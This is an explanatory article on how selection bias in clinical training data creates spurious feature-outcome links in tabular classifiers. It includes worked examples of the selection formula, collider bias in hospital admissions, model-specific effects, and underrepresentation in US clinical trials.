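# Selection Bias in Clinical Training Data and the Robustness of Tabular Classifiers

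## Clinical tables, classifiers and the problem of selected patients

Clinical classifiers are statistical models that sort patients into categories, such as ill or not ill, using recorded features like age, blood pressure and laboratory results. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for covid-19, and notes that clinicians routinely use very few prediction models. Developers fit these models to data on past patients, who are seldom a random sample of the people the models will later classify. Trials exclude some groups, and a hospital's records cover only people who reach the hospital. A classifier can therefore learn patterns in how patients were selected as well as patterns of the disease.

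Diabetes prediction offers a simple case. In *Large Language Models as Attribution Regularizers for Efficient Model Training*, Vukadin, Šilić and Delač (2025) took a public table of 768 patients, 34.9% of them with diabetes, and removed every diabetic under 50 from the training data. A classifier fitted to the remaining data may well assign a low probability of diabetes to a 35-year-old with very high blood glucose, because every patient under 50 in those data was free of the disease. This gap was deliberate, but a similar one could arise unplanned, for instance if a clinic enrolled its diabetics from a service for older people and its healthy comparison group from all ages.

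### Tables and the models that learn from them

A clinical table has one row per patient, one column per feature, and a column for the outcome label, which the classifier has to predict. Table sizes vary widely. Those that Vukadin and colleagues used include tables of 277 breast cancer patients, 686 heart attack patients with 91 features each, and 253,680 respondents to a US health survey.

Each common source of clinical tables selects patients differently. Clinical trials enrol volunteers who meet eligibility rules. CRASH-2, a trial in trauma patients that Collins and colleagues use as a worked example, supplies 20,207 rows and 3,089 deaths within 28 days. Health records are a by-product of care, and patients of low socioeconomic status may leave proportionately less data in them, as Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*. Surveys cover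 only the people who answer. Registries list patients with a given diagnosis or procedure, so they miss people whose condition was never diagnosed.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model to make its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. Researchers then test the model on patients whose labels were not used in training and count how often it is right. Many also set aside a third group of patients, the validation set, to monitor training and choose settings.

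A tabular classifier predicts a category from a row of named features. Logistic regression, the oldest classifier in the experiments on selected patients, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. A small neural network passes the features through one or two layers of intermediate units (Vukadin and colleagues used 100 units), so the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as "older than 50?", and a random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the rows. Boosted trees also combine many trees but grow them in sequence, so that each new tree corrects errors made by the earlier ones. XGBoost and CatBoost are popular programs for this.

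Developers train a pretrained tabular model once, on a very large number of synthetic tables. Given a real table, the model uses the labelled rows to predict the unlabelled ones, without any fitting to the new data. The best-known family is TabPFN. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from the family's developer, Prior Labs, boosted trees were the reliable default for decades, but over the past year pretrained models have displaced them as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small and medium size. In medicine, however, logistic regression and single decision trees remain common because a clinician can inspect how they reach an answer.

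### Scoring a classifier

The usual score is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive patient above a random negative one. Take five patients to whom a model gives these probabilities of diabetes:

| Patient | Predicted probability | Has diabetes? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.7 | no |
| C | 0.6 | yes |
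| D | 0.3 | no |
| E | 0.2 | no |

Suppose patients A and C have the disease and patients B, D and E do not. This gives six pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The model ranks A above all three healthy patients, and C above D and E but below B. It orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the model ranks the healthy patient above the diseased one in most pairs.

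AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. If the model halved all five probabilities, the score would stay at 0.83, but a doctor who relied on them would underestimate everyone's risk. This matters for selected data because removing diabetics from a table also lowers the apparent frequency of diabetes. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends that developers report AUROC together with a calibration plot (which compares predicted with observed risk), a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predicted probabilities in each outcome category. A study that reports only AUROC can show that selection damaged a model's ranking of patients, but not whether the probabilities are still usable.

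### Selection bias, spurious correlation and robustness

Selection bias is a difference between the patients in a dataset and the population of interest, caused by how the patients were selected. Different kinds of selection can affect a classifier differently. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) distinguish selection that depends on the input features, on the outcome, or on both. If a study enrolled fewer young people, whether or not they had diabetes, the risk of diabetes at each age would stay the same. In the diabetes example, the chance of entry depends on age and diabetes together, which changes the relationship between them.

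The altered link is an instance of a spurious correlation, a term with several meanings. Statisticians use it for any association that is not causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveys how machine learning researchers use the term and finds that few rely on causal definitions. Researchers instead call a correlation spurious when it is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise to unseen data, would not be used by a human, or does social harm when used. Bell and Wang also show that the statistical meaning fits prediction badly, because an association that is not causal can still be useful for prediction. For example, tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so one predicts the other quite well even though neither causes the other.

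For clinical tables, it is useful to define a spurious correlation as a link between a feature and the outcome that holds in the training data but is absent, weaker or reversed among the patients the model will serve. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which the feature must carry no information about the outcome. Age would not qualify, because older people do have diabetes more often. The deletion makes this link look stronger than it is. This makes the clinical problem harder than the textbook one, because dropping age from the model would remove some genuine information along with the excess.

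Robustness is the broadest of these terms. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 publications for *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* and found eight kinds of problem that models were meant to withstand, among them noisy inputs, missing values, wrong labels and deliberate attacks. The one relevant here is "external data and domain shift", which concerns performance on different populations or in different care settings. A classifier can handle missing values well and still fail on the kind of patient its training data left out.

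### Why a random split does not reveal the problem

Most developers check a classifier by setting aside a random part of the table, perhaps 30% of the rows, and testing on it. This guards against overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in the training data. Collins and colleagues show how large this problem can be by repeatedly fitting a mortality model to subsets of the CRASH-2 data, using four clinical features and ten columns of noise. A model fitted to all the available data had an AUROC of 0.815, but models fitted to small samples had AUROCs from 0.7 to just under 1 on the patients used to train them.

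Testing on a random split of the data does not detect selection bias, because the patients in the training and test parts were all selected in the same way. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two parts "independent" because they come from one dataset and one data source. An invented population of 1,000 people illustrates the consequence.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Without diabetes | 480 | 220 |
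| With diabetes, whole population | 120 | 180 |
| With diabetes, after selection | 0 | 180 |

Suppose a crude model gives everyone aged 50 or over a high risk and everyone younger a low one. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.64 in the whole population but 0.84 among the selected patients, because selection removed 120 diabetics whom the model would have ranked at the bottom. A random split of the selected table would also give an AUROC close to 0.84, however large the table was. Testing on such a split therefore hides the model's fault and inflates its score, so a developer comparing two classifiers this way could well pick the one that relies more on age.

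More elaborate forms of internal testing share this limitation. Cross-validation, which uses each part of the table in turn as the test set, and bootstrapping, which resamples the rows many times, both estimate performance only in the population the table represents. Leaving out one whole hospital or region at a time is a stricter test. The ISARIC 4C model, which predicts deterioration in covid-19 patients, had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.77 when tested this way on 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK. This is good evidence that the model works across regions, but if all nine regions selected patients by the same rule, the test would not detect any resulting bias.

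Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when the data misrepresent the target population, a model can predict well in the data but be systematically wrong in the population, and that this error cannot be detected from the data without knowing how the bias arose. Detecting it requires outside information, either from patients who entered the data by another route or from knowledge of how patients were selected.

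### Overall accuracy, accuracy for a group, and unequal treatment

Discussions of biased medical data often treat three questions as one, though each needs different evidence. The first is whether the classifier does worse across all the patients it will serve. Vukadin and colleagues address this question by reporting a single AUROC per table over all test patients. If selection removed only a small group from the training data, a model may be wrong about nearly everyone in that group while its overall AUROC falls only slightly.

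Checking whether accuracy falls for a particular group requires a separate score for that group. Xu and colleagues cite Face2Gene, a program that recognises Down syndrome from facial photographs, which was 80% accurate for Caucasian patients and 36.8% accurate for African patients. Ye and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to ordinary training, which minimises the average error and so can leave a high error in a small group. They contrast it with methods that minimise the error of the worst-off group. The choice of score also matters. If the crude model calls everyone under 50 in the invented population healthy and everyone else diabetic, it is right about 80% of the younger people and only 45% of the older ones. Plain accuracy therefore makes the model look better for younger people, even though it misses every diabetic among them.

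Unequal treatment concerns how a model's output affects people in different groups, and researchers have several formal criteria for it. Xu and colleagues illustrate them with an intensive care alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Demographic parity requires the alarm to sound for the same share of patients in each group. Equalized odds requires it to detect the same share of sepsis cases in each group, and to sound falsely for the same share of patients who do not develop sepsis. Outside special cases, such as groups with equal rates of disease, no model can meet all the usual criteria at once.

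Pfohl and colleagues argue that the presence or absence of a gap in accuracy between groups does not show whether a model is fair, even when the data are representative. For example, suppose a model gives every patient's true risk. If half the patients in one group have a risk of 10% and half a risk of 90%, the model's AUROC in that group is 0.90. In another group, split equally between risks of 40% and 60%, its AUROC is only 0.60, because patients with similar risks are harder to rank. Selected data make the comparison even less reliable, because the scores for each group may be wrong for the population. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that fairness depends on the effects of the decisions people make with a model's help, which performance scores do not measure.

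### The basic experiment

Researchers can study these failures by creating the selection themselves. They alter the training patients, leave the test patients unchanged, and compare the resulting classifier with one trained on unaltered data. For example, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, removed 70% of the women with high cholesterol from the training data of a heart disease table. They trained the comparison model on a random sample of the same size, so that having fewer patients could not by itself explain a difference. A harsher version also alters the test patients, so that the link created in the training data is reversed. When the link was extreme, the ordinary models in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) did worse than chance. When the test patients are left unchanged, the original table stands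 in for the population, although its own patients were also selected in some way.

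## How selection creates a link between a feature and an outcome

Removing patients from a training table changes the link between a feature and the outcome only in some cases, and probability theory gives the exact size of the change. Let Y be 1 for a patient who is ill and 0 for one who is not, and let x be the patient's recorded features. The selection variable S is 1 for patients in the training data and 0 for everyone else. A doctor needs P(Y=1 | x), the chance of illness given the features. The training data contain only patients with S = 1, so a classifier fitted to them estimates P(Y=1 | x, S=1) instead.

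### The selection formula

Bayes' rule relates these two chances. Among people with features x,

P(Y=1 | x, S=1) = P(S=1 | x, Y=1) × P(Y=1 | x) / P(S=1 | x).

The same equation holds with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1. Dividing one by the other cancels P(S=1 | x) and leaves odds on both sides, where the odds of an event are its chance divided by the chance that it does not happen (a 20% risk means odds of 0.25). The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so taking logarithms gives the selection formula:

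logit P(Y=1 | x, S=1) = logit P(Y=1 | x) + log ( P(S=1 | x, Y=1) / P(S=1 | x, Y=0) ).

The left side is the log odds of illness that a flexible classifier would learn from unlimited data on selected patients. The right side is the true log odds in the population plus a selection term. This term is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability that ill people enter the data divided by the probability that healthy people with the same features do. If both are equally likely to enter, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the classifier learns the true risk. If the ill are half as likely to enter as the healthy, the learned odds are half the true odds.

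Economists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (Heckman, 2013; first published in 1979) treated the bias from non-random samples as an ordinary case of "omitted variables". The selection formula can be read the same way. The selection term varies with x, but the model omits it, so the fitting procedure attributes its effect to whichever features vary with it.

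### A worked example

In an invented population of 1,000 patients, half are under 50. Of the younger patients, 100 are ill, as are 200 of the older ones. The data leave out 75% of the ill patients under 50 and include everyone else.

| Group | Patients | Chance of entry | Patients in the selected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, ill | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Under 50, healthy | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| 50 and over, ill | 200 | 1 | 200 |
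| 50 and over, healthy | 300 | 1 | 300 |

In the population, the odds of illness are 200/300, or 0.67, for older patients and 100/400, or 0.25, for younger ones. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly age and illness are associated, is 2.67. In the selected data, the odds for younger patients fall to 25/400, or 0.0625, and the odds ratio rises to 10.67.

Selection multiplies the odds ratio by exactly 4. Ill older patients are as likely to enter the data as healthy ones, so the ratio of their selection probabilities is 1. For younger patients, this ratio is 0.25. Dividing 1 by 0.25 gives the selection odds ratio, 4. In general, the odds ratio in the selected data equals the true odds ratio times the selection odds ratio. This follows from subtracting the selection formula for younger patients from the formula for older ones.

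Selection also makes age look like a better predictor than it is. Ranking patients by age group alone gives an AUROC of 0.62 in the population and 0.73 in the selected data. A classifier trained on the selected patients would put the risk for someone under 50 at about 6%, but the true risk is 20%. Collecting data on ten times as many patients in the same way would make the 6% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 20%.

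### Which kinds of selection change the link

Other ways of removing patients from the same population have quite different effects. In the table below, "age AUROC" is the AUROC among the remaining patients when age group is the only predictor.

| Patients removed | Under 50: ill / healthy | 50 and over: ill / healthy | Risk under 50 | Risk at 50 and over | Odds ratio | Age AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
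| None | 100 / 400 | 200 / 300 | 20% | 40% | 2.67 | 0.62 |
| 75% of the under-50s | 25 / 100 | 200 / 300 | 20% | 40% | 2.67 | 0.57 |
| 75% of the ill | 25 / 400 | 50 / 300 | 6% | 14% | 2.67 | 0.62 |
| 50% of the under-50s, then 50% of the remaining ill | 25 / 200 | 100 / 300 | 11% | 25% | 2.67 | 0.60 |
| 75% of the ill under-50s | 25 / 400 | 200 / 300 | 6% | 40% | 10.67 | 0.73 |
| All of the ill under-50s | 0 / 400 | 200 / 300 | 0% | 40% | infinite | 0.79 |

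**Selection on features only.** If 75% of the under-50s are missing whether or not they are ill, the selection term is zero and the risk at each age stays the same. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) shows that this kind of selection does not affect logistic regression, given enough data and some chance of every kind of patient entering. The proof assumes that the model has the right form. Suppose a disease is most dangerous to infants and the very old, but a developer fits a model in which risk can only rise or only fall with age. Trained mostly on adults over 40, the model will learn that risk rises with age and will rate infants as the safest patients. Castro and colleagues likewise note that models that are too simple can learn spurious dependencies even when the true relationship is the same everywhere.

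Zadrozny tested this on a public census table by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data, then scoring the models on unaltered test data. As the training set grew, logistic regression trained on the biased sample came to perform as well as logistic regression trained on a random sample. Naive Bayes, a classifier that assumes features are independent within each class, made more errors as the biased sample grew.

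**Selection on the outcome only.** If 75% of the ill are missing at every age, the selection term is log 0.25, or about −1.39, for everybody. All the predicted risks are too low, but the order of the patients and the AUROC do not change. Odds ratios do not change either, and case-control studies, in which researchers deliberately recruit more ill people than a random sample would contain, rely on this. Risk ratios can change: in the table above, the older group's risk is 2.0 times the younger group's in the population and 2.4 times after 75% of the ill are removed. Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, state that selecting on the outcome leaves risk ratios intact as well, but this is true in their example because the two conditions are unrelated.

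**Selection on feature and outcome.** When selection depends on both the feature and the outcome, the selection term can differ from one patient to the next, and the link changes with it. This happens when the ill are under-represented (or over-represented) more in one age group than in another. If half of the younger patients drop out and then half of the ill, the two effects multiply. Ill patients are then half as likely to enter the data as healthy patients of the same age, whatever that age is, and the odds ratio remains 2.67.

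Under-representation alone therefore does not create a spurious correlation. Four of the tables contain exactly 25 ill patients under 50, and in three of those four the odds ratio is correct. A developer who counts the young, or even the young and ill, cannot tell whether the data overstate the effect of age. The developer needs to know whether the chance of entry for ill people, relative to healthy people, was the same in every group. Even when it was, 25 patients give a much less precise estimate than 100. The AUROC can also fall when the link between age and illness is intact. It fell to 0.57 when both ill and healthy younger patients were missing, because fewer pairs of patients differed in age.

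Zadrozny considers selection that depends only on the features the most important case in practice, and notes that it requires the features to include every variable that affected selection. This condition is hard to meet in clinical tables, because people often see a doctor for pain or tiredness that the table does not record. Illness causes both symptoms, so of two people with identical rows, the one who is ill is more likely to enter the table. Selection therefore depends on the outcome as well as the features.

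### When no correction exists

If a developer knows the chances of entry, and none of them is zero, they can also use the selection formula to correct for selection. In the worked example, subtracting log 0.25 from the learned log odds for patients under 50 restores the true risk of 20%. Reweighting gives the same result by counting each of the 25 remaining patients four times.

Selected data do not show how likely ill and healthy people were to be included. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved that P(Y | x) can be recovered from selected data alone, without further assumptions, if and only if selection is independent of the outcome given the features. Their proof includes the construction of two populations that look identical after selection. For example, suppose half of the people in one population are ill, and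 20% of the ill and 80% of the healthy enter the data. In the other population, 20% of the people are ill, and illness has no effect on entry. Both produce a table in which 20% of the patients are ill, so no amount of selected data or computing can distinguish them.

The odds ratio is easier to recover from selected data than the risk itself. In *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) derived a condition that determines whether the odds ratio can be recovered under any given causal diagram. Applying it requires knowing which variables influenced selection, but not how strongly. Like the exact probabilities of selection, this information has to come from outside the table.

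Removing all the ill patients under 50 creates a worse problem. Their chance of entry is zero, so the selection term is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. The learned log odds are then also minus infinity, whatever the true risk. A population with 100 ill patients under 50 and one with 4,000 would produce the same selected table, with 400 healthy patients under 50 and no ill ones. Even a developer who knows the exact selection rule cannot undo it, because no ill patients under 50 remain to be weighted more heavily.

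Outside information helps only partly. If a survey showed that 20% of people under 50 have the disease, a developer could raise the average prediction for that age group, but could not tell from the survey which of them are ill. To identify them by blood glucose, the developer would have to assume that glucose separates ill from healthy patients under 50 as it does in older patients, and could not test that assumption with the selected data.

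### Colliders and hospital admission

Selection can also create a link that doesn't exist in the population. Joseph Berkson described the best-known case in 1946. Two diseases that are unrelated in the population can be associated among hospital inpatients if both affect the chance of admission. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 1,000 have kidney stones and 1,000 have pneumonia, and that neither makes the other more likely.

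| Condition | People | Chance of admission | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8,100 | 2% | 162 |
| Kidney stones only | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| Pneumonia only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Both | 100 | 60% | 60 |

In the town, 10% of people have pneumonia whether or not they have kidney stones. Among inpatients, 25% of those with kidney stones have pneumonia, against 74% of those without. Selection has changed the odds ratio from 1 to 0.12, which again equals the selection odds ratio, (0.60/0.20) divided by (0.50/0.02). A classifier trained on the hospital's records would treat kidney stones as strong evidence against pneumonia. This would be correct for the hospital's inpatients, because those without kidney stones must have been admitted for another reason, often pneumonia. The same classifier would be badly wrong for people in the town, where the two conditions are unrelated.

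Admission is a collider here, a variable that two others influence. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) argues that many biases with separate names in epidemiology, including volunteer bias, non-response bias and bias from patients dropping out, share this structure. In each, researchers restrict the analysis to certain values of a common effect of two variables. One variable is the exposure or a cause of it, and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. On this definition, selection on features only is not selection bias. The broader definition suits prediction better, because selection on features only can also harm a simple model.

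Selection often creates a negative link, as in the hospital example, but it can also create a positive one. If the chances of admission were 2% with neither condition, 4% with kidney stones alone, 10% with pneumonia alone and 60% with both, the selection odds ratio would be 3 and the two conditions would appear to go together. A causal diagram can therefore show that a link may arise, but the link's direction and size depend on the chances of selection.

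Weiskopf and colleagues give a teaching example of selection that looks harmless. Medical students want to know whether gout and rheumatoid arthritis are related. Some of them read the charts of 10,000 random patients and find a risk ratio of 1.0. Others save time by reading only the charts of the 1,427 who attended the rheumatology clinic, and find a ratio of 0.11, which wrongly suggests that gout protects against rheumatoid arthritis. A requirement meant to ensure accurate diagnoses can introduce the same bias, even if the students don't select patients from the clinic's list. If they accepted only gout diagnoses confirmed by drawing fluid from a joint, they would still select mostly clinic patients, because rheumatologists perform that test more often than family doctors do.

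The two groups in a study may also come from different places. Hernán and colleagues describe a study of whether taking oestrogen after menopause affects the risk of a heart attack. The researchers drew the comparison group largely from women with hip fractures. Oestrogen protects against such fractures, so these women were less likely than others to take it. Oestrogen would then appear to raise the risk of a heart attack even if it had no effect. Many clinical tables combine patients from a specialist clinic with healthy people recruited elsewhere, and any feature that influenced recruitment into only one group can become linked to the disease in the same way.

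Selection bias can sometimes be corrected using a recorded variable. Bareinboim and Pearl (2011) discuss data on oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining. Oestrogen can cause vaginal bleeding, and women who bleed are more likely to see a doctor, so women on oestrogen were over-represented in the data. If oestrogen affects selection only through bleeding, comparing women with the same bleeding status recovers the true odds ratio.

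### When the disease causes the features

Many clinical features are effects of the outcome. For example, diabetes raises blood glucose, and an infection causes fever. The selection formula is the same whichever variable is the cause, but the causal direction affects which parts of the relationship remain stable. If selection depends only on age and illness, then among ill patients of a given age, fever is as common in the selected data as in the population. A model that includes age can therefore learn the correct contribution of fever, and selection distorts only the contribution of age.

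Leaving age out of the model does not remove the distortion. Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*, consider a demographic variable C that affects both the severity of a disease, Y, and a symptom, X, which the disease also affects. In their linear model, the covariance of symptom and severity (a measure of how closely they vary together) is

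Cov(X, Y) = a × Var(Y) + b × Cov(C, Y),

where a is the effect of the disease on the symptom and b is the effect of the demographic variable on it. Selection on C and Y changes Cov(C, Y), so it changes the symptom's apparent link to the disease even though both effects are the same as before. For instance, let a and b be 0.5 and the variance of Y be 1. If Cov(C, Y) is 0.8 in the training data and −0.8 among new patients, then Cov(X, Y) falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A model that used only the symptom would find it a far weaker guide than the training data suggested.

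Chaibub Neto and colleagues give a hypothetical but plausible example of such a reversal. Two hospitals in different cities each receive their city's severe cases because they are the best equipped. One city is mostly white and the other mostly non-white. White patients are over-represented among the severe cases at one hospital and non-white patients at the other, so the link between race and severity points in opposite directions, although the biology is identical. The example shows why researchers test models on a reversed test set as well as on a fixed one.

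### Why trees and linear models take up the link differently

Every classifier that fits the selected data well will learn some of the selection term, because doing so reduces its errors on those data. The kind of model affects how much of the term it learns and which patients get less accurate predictions as a result.

A decision tree chooses each split by how well it separates ill from healthy patients. One common measure is the Gini index, which is 0 for a group in which everyone has the same outcome and 0.5 for an even mixture. Suppose the 1,000 patients also have a blood test that is positive in 70% of the ill and 20% of the healthy at any age. In the population, splitting on the blood test lowers the average Gini index by 0.097 and splitting on age lowers it by 0.020, so the tree starts with the blood test. Once all the ill patients under 50 are missing, the blood test lowers the index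 by 0.070 and age lowers it by 0.079, so the tree starts with age instead.

The greater harm comes when the tree stops splitting the under-50 branch, which is pure because all 400 remaining patients in it are healthy. The tree therefore doesn't use the blood test for this age group, and it gives every new patient under 50 a risk of zero, including those with a positive test, whose true risk is 47%. Its AUROC within this age group is 0.5. If age alone separated all the ill patients from all the healthy ones, the whole tree would consist of that one split.

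Logistic regression without interactions gives the blood test the same weight at every age, so a weight learned from older patients also applies to younger ones. The predicted risks for patients under 50 are still much too low, but patients with a positive test rank above those with a negative one, and the AUROC within this group is 0.75, as high as the blood test allows. This advantage depends on the assumption that the test works equally well at all ages. If it did not, the linear model would be wrong about younger patients in a different way, and the error would not be detectable from the selected data.

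Without regularisation, the weight on age would grow without limit, since a larger weight always fits a group with no ill patients slightly better. Ridge regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which keeps them finite and tends to spread them across correlated features. If two features carry the same information, a weight of 2 on one of them adds 4 to this sum, while a weight of 1 on each adds only 2. A model that divides its weight between age and several correlated measurements depends less on any one of them. Lasso regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights, which is the same in both cases, so it may keep a single feature.

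Linear models also have a weakness when the missing patients are all under 50. The selection term is then a step, with one value below 50 and zero above. A tree can reproduce the step exactly, leaving older patients' predicted risks unchanged. A logistic regression that uses age in years can only fit a straight line, so it lowers the predictions too much for a 20-year-old and too little for a 49-year-old. It may also distort predictions for people in their eighties, whom the selection did not affect.

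The direct evidence on trees is more favourable than this reasoning suggests. C4.5, a standard decision tree program, did very well in Zadrozny's census experiment. Zadrozny had expected it to be sensitive to selection because it judges each question on one feature at a time, and selection on other features can change how useful that question appears. Zadrozny's tentative explanation was that selection distorts the choice of questions but not the frequencies of the outcome in the final groups. This explanation holds when selection depends only on features, as it did in the experiment. When selection depends on both features and the outcome, the frequencies are wrong as well, so the experiment gives little reason to expect trees to do well in that case.

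Ensembles of trees fall between these extremes. A boosted model whose trees each split only once adds up separate effects of age and the blood test, much as logistic regression does. Deeper boosted trees can isolate the under-50s and ignore their test results. A random forest usually considers only some of the features at each split, so some of its trees split on the blood test before age. If those trees stop growing early, they still distinguish between younger patients by their test results. How closely an ensemble resembles a single tree therefore depends on its settings as well as its type.

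## Who is missing from clinical trials and health records

Researchers usually know how many people from each group enrolled in a trial or appear in a hospital's records. They seldom know whether the rate at which ill people were missing, relative to healthy people, differed between groups. Such a difference would distort the link between group and illness in the data.

### Enrolment in trials

In *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs*, Zaaijer and Groen (2025) examined 341 late-stage trials of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2017 to 2023. They compared each trial's shares of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White participants with the US census, and counted a group as adequately represented if its share of the trial was not statistically significantly below its share of the population. Only 20 trials, or 6%, met this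 standard for all four groups. Among trials of drugs approved in 2023, 23% met it for Black participants, 30% for Hispanic participants and 81% for Asian participants. The standard is rough because a small trial can fall well short of a group's population share without the difference being statistically significant, and the FDA's reports did not give the size of individual trials until 2022.

Black patients are severely underrepresented in cancer trials. Hirano, Hanada and Maeda (2026), in *Race and trial region changes in cancer clinical trials*, counted 23,539 participants in the trials behind 92 approvals from 2013 to 2024. Black patients made up between 2.3% and 3.3% of participants throughout, compared with 13.5% of the US population. The Asian share rose from 9.3% in 2013–2016 to 21.4% in 2021–2024, while the share of participants enrolled in Asia rose from 7.4% to 19.7%. Most of the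 increase in Asian participants therefore probably came from trials in Asian countries rather than wider enrolment of Asian Americans. The count leaves out 79 of the 171 eligible approvals because the FDA's documents gave no race or region for them, and those trials may have recruited differently.

The census is a poor benchmark for a disease that is more common in some groups than in others. Gimmen, Taparra and colleagues (2025) argue in *Promoting equitable patient representation in therapeutic clinical trials* for taking each group's burden of disease into account. The participation-to-prevalence ratio does this by dividing a group's share of trial participants by its share of people with the disease. *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* treats a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as adequate. If 30% of the people with some disease were Black, a trial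 with 13.7% Black participants would match the 2023 census but have a ratio of 0.46. Hirano and colleagues cite an analysis of approvals between 2008 and 2018 that found too few Black participants in cancer trials relative to cancer incidence and deaths.

*Advocating for collaboration among key partners to promote diversity in clinical studies* reports that women made up about half of participants in the trials behind drugs approved in 2022 and 2023. But their share has stayed near 40% in cancer trials and in trials for heart, blood, kidney and endocrine disorders that affect both sexes. Whether 40% is too low depends on the disease, since men get some of these conditions more often. The two large counts by race do not cover age, although the FDA advises companies not to automatically exclude older patients.

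These figures all describe enrolment and do not measure how race, sex or age relates to outcomes among participants. Any claim that the data distort those relationships is therefore an inference from unequal numbers.

### How trials lose patients, and when the outcome matters

Eligibility criteria exclude some people from clinical trials before anyone invites them. RAPS's *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility* describes three FDA guidance documents that cover performance status (how well a patient manages daily activities), laboratory values, and washout periods (the required wait after an earlier treatment). Performance status and laboratory values plausibly predict how long a patient will live.

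A trial's outcome, such as death within a year, lies in the future when patients enrol. Enrolment can therefore depend on the outcome only through things that predict it, and this causes trouble when the training table does not record them. Suppose a trial excludes frail patients, and that frailty raises the risk of death equally at any age but is commoner in older people. These numbers are invented:

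| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | 100, of whom 50 die | 400, of whom 200 die |
| Other patients | 900, of whom 90 die | 600, of whom 60 die |
| Risk of death among all patients | 14% | 26% |
| Risk of death among trial participants | 10% | 10% |

The odds of death are 2.2 times as high in the older group among all patients, but age makes no difference among trial participants. A classifier trained on the trial without a column for frailty would give age no weight and underestimate older patients' risk of death in an ordinary clinic. Here, selection hides a real link, whereas in the diabetes example it exaggerated one. If the table recorded frailty, selection would depend only on a feature. The classifier would then be right about patients who are not frail, but would have no data on frail patients.

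Who enrols depends heavily on a trial's location. In the trials that Zaaijer and Groen studied, the Black share of participants rose with the share of participants based in the US, and it averaged 17.7% in trials held entirely there. But location cannot explain the whole shortage of Black participants in cancer trials. Of the participants Hirano and colleagues counted, 33.8% were from North America and 2.8% were Black. Even if all the Black participants had enrolled in North America, they would have made up only about 8% of participants there.

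Distance from a trial site is a feature of the patient and does not by itself change the link between other features and the outcome, but it can in combination with illness. A very sick patient may manage a short taxi ride to the hospital but not a three-hour journey, so participants from distant towns may be healthier than their neighbours with the same disease. A classifier could then learn that living far from a hospital protects people. The cost of taking part has a similar effect, because repeated visits and lost wages are hardest on people who are both poor and ill.

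The consent process also keeps some patients out of trials. *Promoting Diversity through an Understanding of Barriers and Drivers* lists distrust rooted in past injustice and in patients' own experience of mistreatment, language barriers, and a lack of suitable outreach. According to *The association of medical mistrust, clinical trial knowledge*, people with limited English make up 9% of the US population. If they refuse or miss out at the same rate however ill they are, the data will include fewer of them but still show their risk correctly. That condition could easily fail in an emergency trial. If researchers cannot find an interpreter in time for the most urgent cases, the participants with limited English will be the less severely ill, and speaking little English will look like a sign of a good prognosis. These mechanisms are plausible, but the enrolment studies do not test them.

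A 2022 US statute requires companies to submit a diversity action plan, with enrolment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age group, for most pivotal drug trials and some device trials. The provisions remain in law, but AgencyIQ's *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order* explains that when they take effect depends on when the FDA publishes guidance. The FDA issued a draft in June 2024, removed it from its website in January 2025 and restored it a month later under a court order. *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026), from the trial recruitment company DecenTrialz, reports that the FDA had published no final version by late August 2026, so the requirement was not yet in force.

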